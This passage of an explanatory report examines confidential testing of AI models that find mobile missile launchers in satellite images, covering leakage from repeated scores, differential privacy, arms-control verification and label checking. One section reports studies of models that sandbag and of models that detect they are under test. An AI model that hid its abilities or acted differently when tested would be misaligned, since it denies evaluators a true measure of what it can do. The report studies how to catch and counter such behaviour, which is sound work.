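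Engineers measure information in bits. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers, and a result with N possible values carries at most log₂N bits on average.

| What the parties release | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of four bands, such as 100 to 149 launchers found | 4 | 2 bits |
| The number of launchers found, from 0 to 200 | 201 | 7.7 bits |
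| The number found for each of four disguises, with 50 launchers each | 6.8 million | 22.7 bits |
| A yes or no for each of the 1,000 images | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 bits |

A 0.3-megabyte image file contains 2.4 million bits, so nobody could reconstruct a picture from a pass-or-fail result, or even from all 1,000 answers.

The amount of information a result reveals also depends on what the governments expected. If both already thought the model was 90% likely to pass, a pass would reveal only 0.15 bits, while a fail would reveal 3.3 bits. The average, weighted by probability, is about half a bit.

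However, the number of bits is a poor measure of a secret's importance. Whether a rival can find most of a country's mobile missiles is a yes-or-no question, and the answer may matter more to a general staff than any of the 1,000 pictures. Cutting the result to one bit protects the images almost completely, but it still reveals the answer when that is the secret.

### What repeated tests leak

A single result reveals little about any one image, but someone can learn more by changing the model slightly, running the test again and comparing the results. Suppose the model finds 112 launchers and the inspectorate reports the exact count. The model owner then adds a rule that makes the model ignore image 17, and the new count is 111, so image 17 must show a launcher.

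A pass-or-fail result can leak the same information, but more slowly. The owner makes the model ignore the first 500 images, then more or fewer depending on the result, halving the size of the change each time. After about ten tests, the owner has a version that finds exactly 100 launchers, the fewest that will pass. From then on, the owner can suppress one more detection per test, and if the model fails, that image shows a launcher.

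Working out every label would take at least 94 exact counts or 717 pass/fail results, because there are about 2⁷¹⁷ ways to place 200 launchers among 1,000 images.

An owner who can't see image 17 gains little from learning its label, and the state could shuffle the images before each test. But the rule can also depend on what an image shows. If the model ignores every wooded scene and the count falls from 112 to 90, the owner learns that 22 of the launchers the model had found were among trees. The owner could also train the model on its own satellite pictures to recognise a particular valley and report launchers only there. The count would then show whether the state hides launchers in that valley.

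The state could attack the model in a similar way. It could replace 20 launchers under nets with 20 under trees, rerun the test and see whether the score fell.

Organisers of machine learning competitions have dealt with this problem for years, because their contestants see scores on hidden answers and then try again. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs no skill at the task:

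1. Submit many lists of random yes-or-no answers and note each score.
2. Keep the lists that got at least half of the answers right.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the lists that remain.

Each list in the final vote agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and voting combines these small advantages. The gain over guessing grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of hidden answers. Blum and Hardt tried this on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of them used for scoring. The final list scored well above half on those 4,000 but only about half on the other 8,000, because the attacker had learned only about the scored labels. Rounding the scores doesn't stop the attack unless it is coarser than about 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels and just over three for 1,000.

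When a test set is small, a few scores can reveal much about its hidden labels. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) describes a competition with 14 hidden cases from four language models, each labelled "robust" or "spurious". Answering "spurious" every time scored 7. Changing the answer to "robust" for one model's cases raised the score to 8, so that model had one more robust case than spurious ones. After 17 recorded scores, only two of the 16,384 possible sets of labels remained.

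Larger competitions also reveal information about their test data through the scores they report. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), which considers how to run competitions on satellite images, calls repeated score reporting a slow information leak. Its example is the ARC Prize, a reasoning contest whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. The organisers acknowledged that contestants might have adapted to those tasks without seeing them.

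Under Blum and Hardt's remedy, called the Ladder, the organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. In the launcher test, the inspectorate could require an improvement of at least ten launchers. Ignoring image 17 would then have no effect that the model owner could see, and the published count could rise at most 20 times, however many models the owner submitted. The method grew out of work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, who also wrote *The reusable holdout* (2015). Their work was about keeping a test set valid when people choose each new question after seeing earlier answers.

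The protection weakens if one contestant has many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data the Ladder needs then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A model owner could get the same advantage by submitting versions of its model through allies or contractors.

It also weakens when the organiser reports results by category, as Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* They attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten categories each. Their program submitted thousands of random mixtures of two models, then combined those that the feedback favoured. In one version, the program saw a new score only when a mixture set a record for the overall average. In the other, it saw the category scores of any mixture that no earlier mixture had matched or beaten in every category.

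When category scores were visible, the combined model came first on the reused questions in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when only the average was visible. It never came first on fresh questions. Even naming only the best model leaks information in the worst case, because an attacker can enter a model with a known score beside one with an unknown score, see which wins and narrow down the unknown score.

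These attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and no government would allow a rival that many tests of its launcher images. Ordinary contestants also seem to do little damage. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real entries from a photo-quality contest, they found little sign that anyone had adapted to the hidden answers. But a rival intelligence service would try to adapt to them, and the valley model needs only one test with an exact count.

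### Adding noise: differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single image, even if they already know the other 999. It requires the published result to be nearly as likely with that image as with a different one in its place. For any two test sets D and D′ that differ in one image, and any set S of possible results, the method M must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

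The privacy parameter ε limits how much the probability of a given result can change when one image in the set is swapped for another. With ε = 0.5, it can change by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. Someone who thought the set was equally likely to contain either image could become at most about 62% sure which one it contained after seeing the result.

The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The noise has to be large enough to hide the effect of one image. Replacing one of the 200 launcher images with another changes recall by at most 1/200, or half a percentage point. The scale of the noise is that change divided by ε:

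0.5 percentage points ÷ 0.5 = 1 percentage point, or two launchers.

If the model finds 112 launchers, its true recall is 56%, and the published figure will be within three points of that about 95% of the time. The inspectorate can also compare the noisy figure with the 50% threshold and release only a pass or fail, without weakening privacy any further. A model that finds 110 launchers would then wrongly fail about 0.3% of the time, but one that finds 101 would wrongly fail about 30% of the time.

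Each further release weakens the privacy guarantee. By the simplest accounting, the privacy parameters add up, so ten releases at 0.5 each total 5. The probabilities can then differ by a factor of 148, and the person who began at 50% could become more than 99% sure. Averaging ten noisy results for the same model would also cancel much of the noise.

If the total is to stay at 0.5 over ten releases, each release could use only 0.05. The noise scale would rise to ten percentage points, and a model that found 110 launchers would fail each test about 30% of the time. A government that expects to repeat the test must either accept much noisier results or supply new images.

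The protected computation has to generate the noise itself. A model owner who chose the noise could pick a value that turned a fail into a pass, and anyone who knew the value could subtract it from the result.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists differential privacy alongside secure enclaves as a way to keep data confidential when outsiders evaluate a model. In the launcher test, its guarantee covers only one image at a time, but a hiding place may appear in many. If 30 of the 200 pictures come from the same valley, noise of about two launchers will not hide them from a model built to recognise that valley. Hiding all 30 would require 30 times as much noise, with a scale of 30 percentage points, which would make the test useless.

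The noise also doesn't hide what the model can do. Computer scientists designed differential privacy so that organisations could publish facts about a group without exposing its members. That suits a medical study, where the patients' records are secret and the overall finding is harmless, but in the launcher test the overall finding is that the model detects roughly 56% of the launchers, which may be the biggest secret.

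### What each side learns from a pass or a fail

If the model passes, the state learns that a rival can find at least half of its launchers in images like these. It can start moving them more often, build decoys or order more missiles. If the model fails, the state learns that its concealment works and that it can avoid spending money on these measures. The model owner learns whether it can rely on the model in its war plans or needs a better one.

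More detailed results are more useful to the state than to the inspectorate. Suppose the 112 launchers break down as follows:

| How the state hid the launcher | Images | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked in the open | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| Under a camouflage net | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Among trees | 50 | 22 | 44% |
| Disguised as a civilian truck | 50 | 7 | 14% |

The state would now disguise every launcher as a civilian truck. If the model detected the newly disguised launchers no better than the earlier ones, its recall would fall from 56% to 14%, and the owner would have lost most of the model's value without revealing any of its weights.

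The model owner can learn something before the test begins. The two sides have to agree on the type of camera, the sharpness of the images and perhaps the mix of terrain, or the model may not work at all. The state's choice of images shows what it fears a rival could find. If it insists that half the launchers be among trees, that suggests it relies on forests to hide them. If it refuses to include launchers near tunnels, the owner may start looking at tunnels.

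For nuclear forces, the most important number is how many launchers escape detection. Under the simplifying assumption that an attacker destroys every launcher it finds, a state with 200 launchers keeps 100 at a recall of 50%. If recall rises to 75%, the state needs 400 launchers to keep 100, and at 90% it needs 1,000. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) warns of this kind of arms race, because building more missiles is one way to offset a rival's better tracking. Treaties offer less restraint than they did. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

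A pass would also be easy to misread. The model finds launchers in existing pictures, but an attacker has to take the right picture at the right moment and then follow the launcher until a weapon arrives. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American space radar could continuously track China's DF-31 missiles, but still concluded that the missiles' survival was not guaranteed because the American arsenal was so large.

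Long and Green argue that analysts have long overrated how well submarines and mobile missiles can hide, and that the United States had important successes in tracking both during and after the Cold War. A frightened government might assume that a model that passed the launcher test came with equally good tracking.

### When checking a treaty exposes too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states so often fail to agree on arms limits that would save both of them money. A treaty needs enough *transparency* for each side to catch the other cheating, and enough *security* that neither side learns from inspections how to win a war. More inspection increases transparency but reduces security, so no treaty is possible if deterring cheating requires more inspection than is safe.

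Their model makes this precise. Suppose a state considers building banned weapons in secret. In each period it would pay a cost k and succeed with probability λ. Success would bring a gain G, compared with being punished for cheating. Monitoring detects a failed attempt with probability τ, and a successful one becomes obvious. A state that is caught loses the benefits of the treaty, which are worth at most S. If future gains count as much as present ones, the treaty can deter cheating when

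[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, the right side is 5 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so monitoring has to catch at least 44% of failed attempts. If inspectors could catch up to 60% before they learned enough to make an attack worthwhile, any detection rate between 44% and 60% would support a treaty, but no rate would if that limit were 30%.

A state that refused the launcher test to protect its hiding places might be suspected of cheating, as Iraq was when it kept inspectors out of Saddam Hussein's palaces. American officials wanted inspectors to enter the palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But Saddam lived in them, the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but officials in Washington took its refusal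 as evidence of guilt.

States also hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how small its stocks of war material were. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to help it against Germany. A model owner has a similar reason to fear a failing result, since its allies and rivals may believe its surveillance is much better than it is.

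Mobile missiles caused the same difficulty in the INF Treaty talks. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but mobile launchers were smaller and could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The negotiators settled on narrower access, including a sensor at one missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

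In Coe and Vaynman's model, a treaty is always possible if monitoring reveals nothing of military use. The private testing methods are meant to meet that condition, and for many questions they could come close. But the launcher test's one bit of information, unlike the INF sensor's, might help someone destroy missiles, because it measures how easily a rival could find them. Better cryptography can't remove this risk, because it comes from the result itself.

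In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to treaties on AI training. He says that engineers need to separate "the compliance signal from the secret", and wants them to test how much a monitoring system leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines its answers with other data. He also describes a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying shares less, so its rival doubts its compliance more and demands more access. Better analysis can make this worse, because a state has to consider what future AI could extract from data it hands over today. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes a similar point about small satellites and AI, which help a state both check compliance with a treaty and spy.

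In Daley's example, the signal is separate from the secret, because a treaty might limit the size of a training run while the secret might be how a laboratory organises its chips. In the launcher test, the signal is itself the secret if the treaty limits recall. The two differ only if the treaty covers something less sensitive, such as whether a model called civilian can recognise launchers at all.

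### When a government wants its rival to know

Secrecy also has a drawback, because a rival cannot be deterred by a capability it doesn't know about. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses weapons and sensors that stop working once an enemy understands them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret so that the Soviets wouldn't build quieter ones. A spy ring revealed the secret, and the United States took years to recover part of the advantage it had lost.

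If a government claims that it can find its rival's submarines, the rival may not believe it without proof, and the proof may show the rival how to respond. Green and Long argue that before revealing such a capability, a government should weigh whether it has another way to do the same job and how easily the rival can counter it. In 1983 the United States published intercepted Soviet radio traffic after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The method was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces would have been slow and expensive to change. By contrast, the United States reportedly kept an electronic warfare program called CANOPY WING hidden because the Soviets could fairly easily have fixed the weakness it exploited.

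Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* finds that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when they may be able to duplicate it and doubt that the adversary can respond. By these criteria, a government should usually hide a good launcher detector, because nets, trees and false truck bodies are cheap and a missile force can change its habits within months. The case for revealing it is stronger if the government can also find the same launchers with radar, intercepted radio messages or human sources, or if the rival's army is slow to change.

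A private test would change this calculation, because it could prove the claim without showing how the model works. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020), a commentary on Green and Long's research, recommends that governments reveal what they can do while hiding the technical details. Green and Long also advise governments to consider deception, which can show a rival what a capability does while hiding how it works. The United States seems to have done this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviets learn that stealth worked and reportedly fed them false information about how it worked. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it.

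The comparison with stealth is only partly right. Knowing that an aircraft is hard to detect doesn't make it easier to detect, but a state that knows its launchers are easy to find can hide them better even if it doesn't know how the model works. It could use more tree cover, tunnels and decoys all at once.

Governments already have simpler ways to show that they can find something. The National Interest's *North Korea's New ICBMs* describes an American official telling reporters that the United States had detected two North Korean submarines in waters off Japan for about a week. Such details are more convincing than a bare claim. A government could also privately tell a rival where five of the rival's 200 launchers were on a certain date. This would need no cryptography, but it would reveal which hiding places had failed, and it would not show whether the government could find the other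 195.

The danger is greatest in a crisis. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* identifies situations in which a state might reveal a secret capability, such as when it wants to avoid direct military action or reduce the risks of brinkmanship. A government might think a passing test result would make its rival back down. But if the rival concluded that its missiles would not survive a first strike, it might hurriedly disperse them or prepare to use them early.

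### Ways to give away less

The parties can choose a threshold so that the result reveals little beyond what they need to know for the treaty. If both governments mainly want to know that the state's nuclear force would survive, they could set the threshold at 90% instead of 50%. A model that finds 112 of the state's 200 launchers would then fail, as would one that finds 20 or 179. The state would learn that the model missed at least 21 launchers, and the owner would not have to reveal how weak its model was.

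An owner whose model finds 95% of launchers would probably refuse such a test, and the state could guess why. The two sides could make refusals harder to interpret by agreeing on a test schedule years in advance, before either knows how well the model will do.

Mixing other objects into the test hides the model's recall on launchers better, but the inspectorate also learns less about it. If the state adds 50 air-defence vehicles to the 200 launchers and releases only the total, a result of 150 means that the model found between 100 and 150 launchers. With 800 other vehicles and a total of 600, it could have found anywhere from none to all 200, so the inspectorate learns nothing certain about its recall. A small mixture is more useful, mainly because it makes it harder for the model owner to tell which objects the state cares about.

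Limiting repeats is the strongest defence against the attacks on individual images. Both sides would commit to their files, run the test once and use new images the next time. One pass or fail a year for ten years gives away at most ten bits, but the results would still show a trend. If five fails were followed by a pass, the state would know roughly when the model became good enough to worry about.

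Choosing the number of repeats is a political decision as well as a technical one. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a measurement, and the two sides never agreed on one. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

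Delaying the result could protect details that lose their value with time. The parties could publish a commitment to the scores for each type of disguise and open it five years later, when the owner had replaced the model. But a state may use the same trucks and valleys for decades. Delay would also suit a research project better than an inspection, because an inspectorate can't enforce a treaty with a result it isn't allowed to see.

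The parties could also restrict who gets the result. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect everything and report only whether a state is complying, which would avoid the trade-off in principle. Both sides would have to believe that the third party was impartial and free of spies. In the launcher test, the inspectorate never sees the images, so a spy on its staff could steal only the score, which is an improvement on the inspections in Iraq.

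The inspectorate could not keep the score secret for long if it had to act on the score. If a pass obliged the model owner to stop using the model, the state would learn the result from the order to stop, and both governments would conclude from the lack of an order that the model had failed.

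## Whether a test on unseen data can be believed

Suppose the launcher test runs as agreed, nothing leaks, and the model finds 112 of the 200 launchers. The inspectorate still has to decide how much to trust that result without having seen the images or the model.

### Checking images that nobody may see

Even an honest state could get its labels wrong. In *MilChat*, Köksal and Alatan (2025) collected satellite pictures of surface-to-air missile sites from coordinates that enthusiasts had posted online. They needed a military imagery expert to judge whether each picture showed a site. In the launcher test, the expert judging the pictures would work for the state.

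A few false labels can change the result. If 20 of the 200 "launcher" images show empty ground, a model with a true recall of 55% will find about 99 of the 180 real launchers, one short of the 100 needed to pass.

A state can also manipulate the difficulty of a test using only genuine images. *MilChat* shows how much this matters. Köksal and Alatan ran a large public model on their pictures and sorted them by whether its description mentioned anything military. They trained their own model on 101 of the pictures that the large model had recognised, and tested it on another 15 of these and 188 that the large model had missed. The large model had therefore recognised 38% of all these missile-site pictures but only 7% of the ones in the test. They wanted a hard test and explained how they made it, but a state could sort its launcher images the same way without disclosing it.

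Drawing the images at random from an archive that the state has already committed to makes this harder, provided that neither side controls the draw:

1. The state and the inspectorate each pick a secret random number and publish a commitment to it.
2. Both reveal their numbers.
3. A public formula turns the sum into a list of images.

Each side fixes its number before it sees the other's, so neither can steer the draw. The rules should count a refusal to reveal a number as a failed test. Otherwise, the side that reveals last could back out of a draw it disliked. The draw gives a fair sample of the archive, but the state may already have filled the archive with easy or hard pictures.

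Opening ten images, as in the earlier example with decoys, does not give a reliable check. If 20 of the 200 labels are false, the inspectorate has to open 27 images to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only ten are false, it has to open 51, which reveals about a quarter of the state's hiding places.

The state could reduce the damage by choosing an inspector it has cleared itself, perhaps from a neutral country. The inspector would look at the images in the state's reading room and report only whether each label was right. The state could also cut every image into tiles and commit to each tile separately. It would then open the tile with the truck while keeping the valley around it hidden, though the inspector could no longer judge how hard the launcher was to spot.

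Besides a trial run on commercial images, the parties can mix *control images*, whose contents the inspectorate already knows, into the secret test itself. If the model finds 45 of 50 controls in an open test but only 20 in the secret one, something has gone wrong. The controls have to look like the other images, because a dishonest owner could build a model that does well only on pictures from a commercial camera. Inspectors could stand beside a launcher while the state's own satellite passes overhead, so that they know what the picture shows without seeing it. This wouldn't tell them whether the labels on the other images are right, and a launcher parked for inspectors is probably easier to find than one hidden in a crisis.

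### What 200 launchers can show

The score also depends on luck. For a true recall p and n launchers, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With a recall of 50% and 200 launchers, the margin is about 7 percentage points either way. A model with a true recall of 45% would pass the test about 9% of the time, and one with 55% would fail about 7% of the time. Cutting the margin to 3 points would take nearly 1,070 launchers.

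The state could photograph the same launchers repeatedly, but the inspectorate would learn less from pictures of one place than from pictures of many places. The 318 missile-site pictures in *MilChat* came from only 129 sites. Suppose the 200 launcher images came from 40 hiding places, with five pictures of each, and the model always found either all five or none. The test would contain 40 independent results, and the margin of error would be more than 15 percentage points.

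A score of zero also has a margin of error. If the model finds none of the 200 launchers, its true recall could still be about 1.5%, because a model with that recall would miss all 200 about one time in twenty. Even a recall of 1.5% can matter, because a satellite can photograph the same launcher many times. If each picture gave an independent 1.5% chance, 100 pictures would give a 78% chance of finding the launcher at least once. In practice the chances are not independent, since a net that hides a launcher in one picture will probably hide it in the next.

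Measuring the false alarm rate takes even larger samples. A model that raises no false alarms on the 800 empty images could still have a true false alarm rate of 0.37%. A region 1,000 kilometres across contains a million squares of one square kilometre each, so the model could raise up to 3,700 false alarms in one search. Köksal and Alatan report a *precision* of 98%, meaning that 98% of their model's alarms were right, with a recall of just over 80%. But two thirds of their test images showed missile sites, so these figures imply about three false alarms per 100 civilian images. That rate would mean tens of thousands of false alarms across the same region.

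### Simulated and borrowed images

An inspectorate that needs more launchers to test on could simulate them, and using simulated images would also keep the real ones secret. Researchers have studied this mostly with radar, which builds an image from radio echoes and works at night and through cloud.

A standard dataset for such studies is SAMPLE, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) describes it as about 1,300 pairs of images covering ten types of vehicle. Each pair has one real radar measurement and one simulation. In the hardest version of the task, a model trains only on the simulations and must then recognise the real vehicles.

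In *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, Inkawhich (2025) ran this task at the same laboratory and also tested on two sets of purely measured images: MSTAR, an older set of military vehicles, and ATRNet-STAR, which covers 40 types of civilian vehicle. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) trained models for the French defence ministry entirely on simulations, starting from 3D models of vehicles that they found on the internet. In the table, each pair of rows with the same source and set of vehicles uses the same kind of model.

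| Source | Vehicles | Trained on | Tested on | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkawhich | Ten military types | Measured images | Measured images | 99.4% |
| Inkawhich | Ten military types | Simulated images | Measured images | 72.4% |
| Inkawhich | 40 civilian types | Measured, mixed conditions | Measured, same conditions | 99.4% |
| Inkawhich | 40 civilian types | Measured, plain backgrounds | Measured, cluttered backgrounds | 47.6% |
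| Camus and colleagues | Ten military types | Simulated images | Simulated images | 93.6% |
| Camus and colleagues | Ten military types | Simulated images | Measured images | 87% |

The first pair is only a rough comparison, because SAMPLE and MSTAR share just five vehicle types. The second pair matters more for launchers, since every image in it is real. Changing only the background halved the score, so a model that finds launchers on open ground may not find them at the edge of a forest.

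In the last pair, a test on simulated images would have overstated the model's ability by nearly seven points, even though Camus and colleagues had distorted those images to imitate the difference from real ones. Small physical details also mattered. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground, and a model trained on simulations without those bounces scored only 78% on the real vehicles. Simulating the ground as a flat surface raised the score to 79%, and the best rough surface raised it to 86%. As far as the researchers know, all the real vehicles stood in one field, so other ground might give different results.

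Good results on SAMPLE may also overstate how well a method works. Earlier researchers scored almost 95% on it, but Camus and colleagues report that the score fell to 66% in a slightly less favourable set-up. The makers of SAMPLE had matched the simulations closely to the actual vehicles. According to *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), they also shifted the real images so that each vehicle sat exactly where it did in the simulation, which is only possible when every real image has a simulated counterpart. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) adds that vehicles in the field may differ a lot from the 3D models.

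In all these simulation experiments, the models learned from simulations. The launcher test would instead use simulations to test a model that had probably learned from real images. A low score could then result from differences between the simulated launchers and the real ones in the model's training images. The inspectorate could check for this by running a public model on both the simulated and the secret images in the protected computer and releasing only the difference between the two scores. A large difference would be a warning, but a small one wouldn't guarantee that the secret model would also score similarly on both sets of images.

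A model may have trained on the public satellite pictures used to test it. To avoid this, Lai, Qi and colleagues (2026) gathered 10,738 new military-related images for *RRS-10K* from providers such as Google Earth and Maxar. But they plan to put the images online, where later models can train on them.

### Whether the tested model is the one in service

Even with the right images, a test may use the wrong model. Bucknall and colleagues note that a company may want to use one version for the test and another for its customers, because each can be tuned for its purpose. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about the model. A verifier could then check whether the tested and released versions match.

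Exact matching would fail whenever the owner updated the model. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose *audit trails*, tamper-proof records of every change, so that a verifier could confirm that the model in service differs only slightly from the one tested. They also suggest repeating the test on the model in service, which is rarely possible with a military one. Their fallback is for spies and other intelligence sources to look for signs that a much better model is in use. For example, if a rival's aircraft kept turning up near well-hidden launchers, a recall of 10% in the test would be hard to believe.

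An AI company could cheat on a test more easily than Volkswagen did, whose cars needed software to recognise an emissions test. Bucknall and colleagues note that an AI developer usually knows when a test is happening and keeps control of the model. The owner of the launcher model could therefore submit a weaker model for testing.

A model could also detect the test on its own. One in five test images shows a launcher, while in service almost none do, so a model that retained information from earlier images could detect the difference. The inspectorate can prevent this by starting a fresh copy of the model for each image and removing file names and dates. These steps do not help if the owner has submitted the wrong model.

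### Should the owner know how the test works?

Volkswagen's engineers knew the test procedure in detail and designed their software around it. Bucknall and colleagues think it reasonable to suppose that the engineers couldn't have done this without that knowledge, and argue from this that some test methods should be kept secret from model owners.

The two main arguments for openness are that outsiders can't judge the quality of a test whose methods they can't see, and that the owner often knows best how to get good results from its model. Anthropic made the second point after the evaluator now called METR audited one of its models. When Anthropic read the final report, it realised it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach.

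*RRS-10K* may contain the kind of error that a model's owner could catch. Gemini-3-Flash had the highest average of the 43 general models that Lai and colleagues tested, at 71% without extra training. But it scored exactly zero on drawing a box around a named object, as did several versions of Qwen3-VL, another strong family of models. The best model on that task, GPT-5.4, scored 50%. Lai and colleagues conclude that current models are poor at locating objects in such images, but a score of exactly zero from such capable models could also mean that they wrote the coordinates in a format the scoring program didn't expect. Their developers could probably have checked this quickly.

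Bucknall and colleagues answer that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators without publishing their methods, and that tests could be more open on less sensitive subjects. They would also rather give evaluators more access to the model than give owners more access to the test. The evaluators might then have to rediscover what the owner already knew, but they would stay independent.

A rival government has a stronger case than a company for openness about the test, because the other side might design an unfair one. In the launcher test, both sides could agree on the rules in advance, including the type of camera, the coordinate format, what counts as finding a launcher and the cap on false alarms. The places, dates and control images could stay secret until the owner had committed to its model. The owner could then check that the test was fair but not prepare for particular pictures.

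### Models that hide what they can do

None of this shows whether the submitted model is performing at its best. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic studied this problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five language models, some of which hid part of their ability on certain tests. A second team could not reliably tell which ones did, even after examining the models' internal workings.

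A short period of training on the test task worked better, restoring the full performance of every model that had been underperforming on purpose. But some of the other models improved too, so a higher score after training didn't prove that a model had underperformed on purpose. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training for now to remove hidden underperformance rather than to detect it. They caution that they studied only a few models, all language models, and that full performance may be harder to restore in models that underperform for other reasons. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to show that a test has brought out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced AI system.

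The inspectorate could use the same approach inside the protected computer. It would train the model briefly on 50 of the launcher images and test it on the other 150, which would widen the margin of error from 7 to 8 points. Both sides would then have to destroy the trained copy, because it would have learned something about how the state hides its launchers. The inspectorate would not need to decide whether the owner had cheated, but it would be measuring a model with extra training.

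### How few images a model needs

That result may be closer to what the state wants to know, because an owner could carry out the same training after the inspectors had left. Refael, Aides and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-Fly OVD Adaptation with FLAME*, describe a method from Google Research that needs about 30 labelled examples:

1. A general detector searches the images for anything that might match a short description, such as "container crane".
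2. The program picks about 30 of the candidates it is least sure about, choosing ones that differ from each other.
3. A person marks each one as right or wrong.
4. A small classifier learns from those marks and filters the remaining candidates.

The adaptation takes about a minute per object type on an ordinary processor. On one set of aerial images, *average precision*, a score that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms, rose from 3% to 95% for container cranes and from 32% to 87% for large vehicles. *Earth AI* (2025) describes a larger Google system that uses the method.

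It doesn't always work. The score for planes fell from 78% to 54%, and for tennis courts from 77% to 1%. For airports and train stations, the detector found no candidates, so a person had nothing to mark. An inspectorate could therefore ask whether the launcher model ranks launchers even slightly above empty ground. If it does, a few labels may be enough to make it useful, so a low score is more reassuring when it doesn't.

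A version check on the detector's weights alone would miss the separate classifier that FLAME adds, because FLAME leaves the general detector unchanged. The check would have to cover every program between the image and the final answer.

Other methods retrain the model itself. Köksal and Alatan (2025), in *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards*, retrained a small public model with 2 billion parameters. Before training, the model correctly located 9.5% of the objects described to it. Training on a single example gave scores between 8.5% and 29.2%, depending on the example, while 128 examples raised the score to 51.7% and 2,000 raised it to 61.8%. The scores after training come from the best point in each training run, so they somewhat overstate performance.

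*MilChat* comes closest to a military case. Its model, of the same size, trained on only 101 pictures of missile sites and 200 civilian ones, and then recognised more than 80% of the missile sites in the test. A model 36 times larger had missed most of those. But missile sites are fixed and often have a distinctive circular layout, so a truck under trees is probably harder to learn to recognise.

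Unlabelled images help too. In Inkawhich's radar tests with up to 100 labelled images per vehicle type, a model that had already trained on unlabelled images from the same collection beat the next best by more than 20 points. An air force with years of unlabelled reconnaissance pictures may therefore need few labelled images of launchers, which it could get from military parades, commercial satellites or spies.

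Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that this makes rivals' intentions harder to judge. General models are easy to convert from civilian to military use, and a state can't be sure what a rival's model could do after more training on particular data. A civilian mapping model that finds none of the 200 launchers might find many of them after another week of training.

No single test can therefore establish that a model cannot recognise launchers. The inspectorate could instead report whether the model passed as submitted and whether it passed after training on 50 launcher images. If the model failed both times, the state would have some reassurance, at least until the model's owner obtained more images or a better model. If it failed the first time and passed the second, the state should assume that its rival could soon find the launchers.
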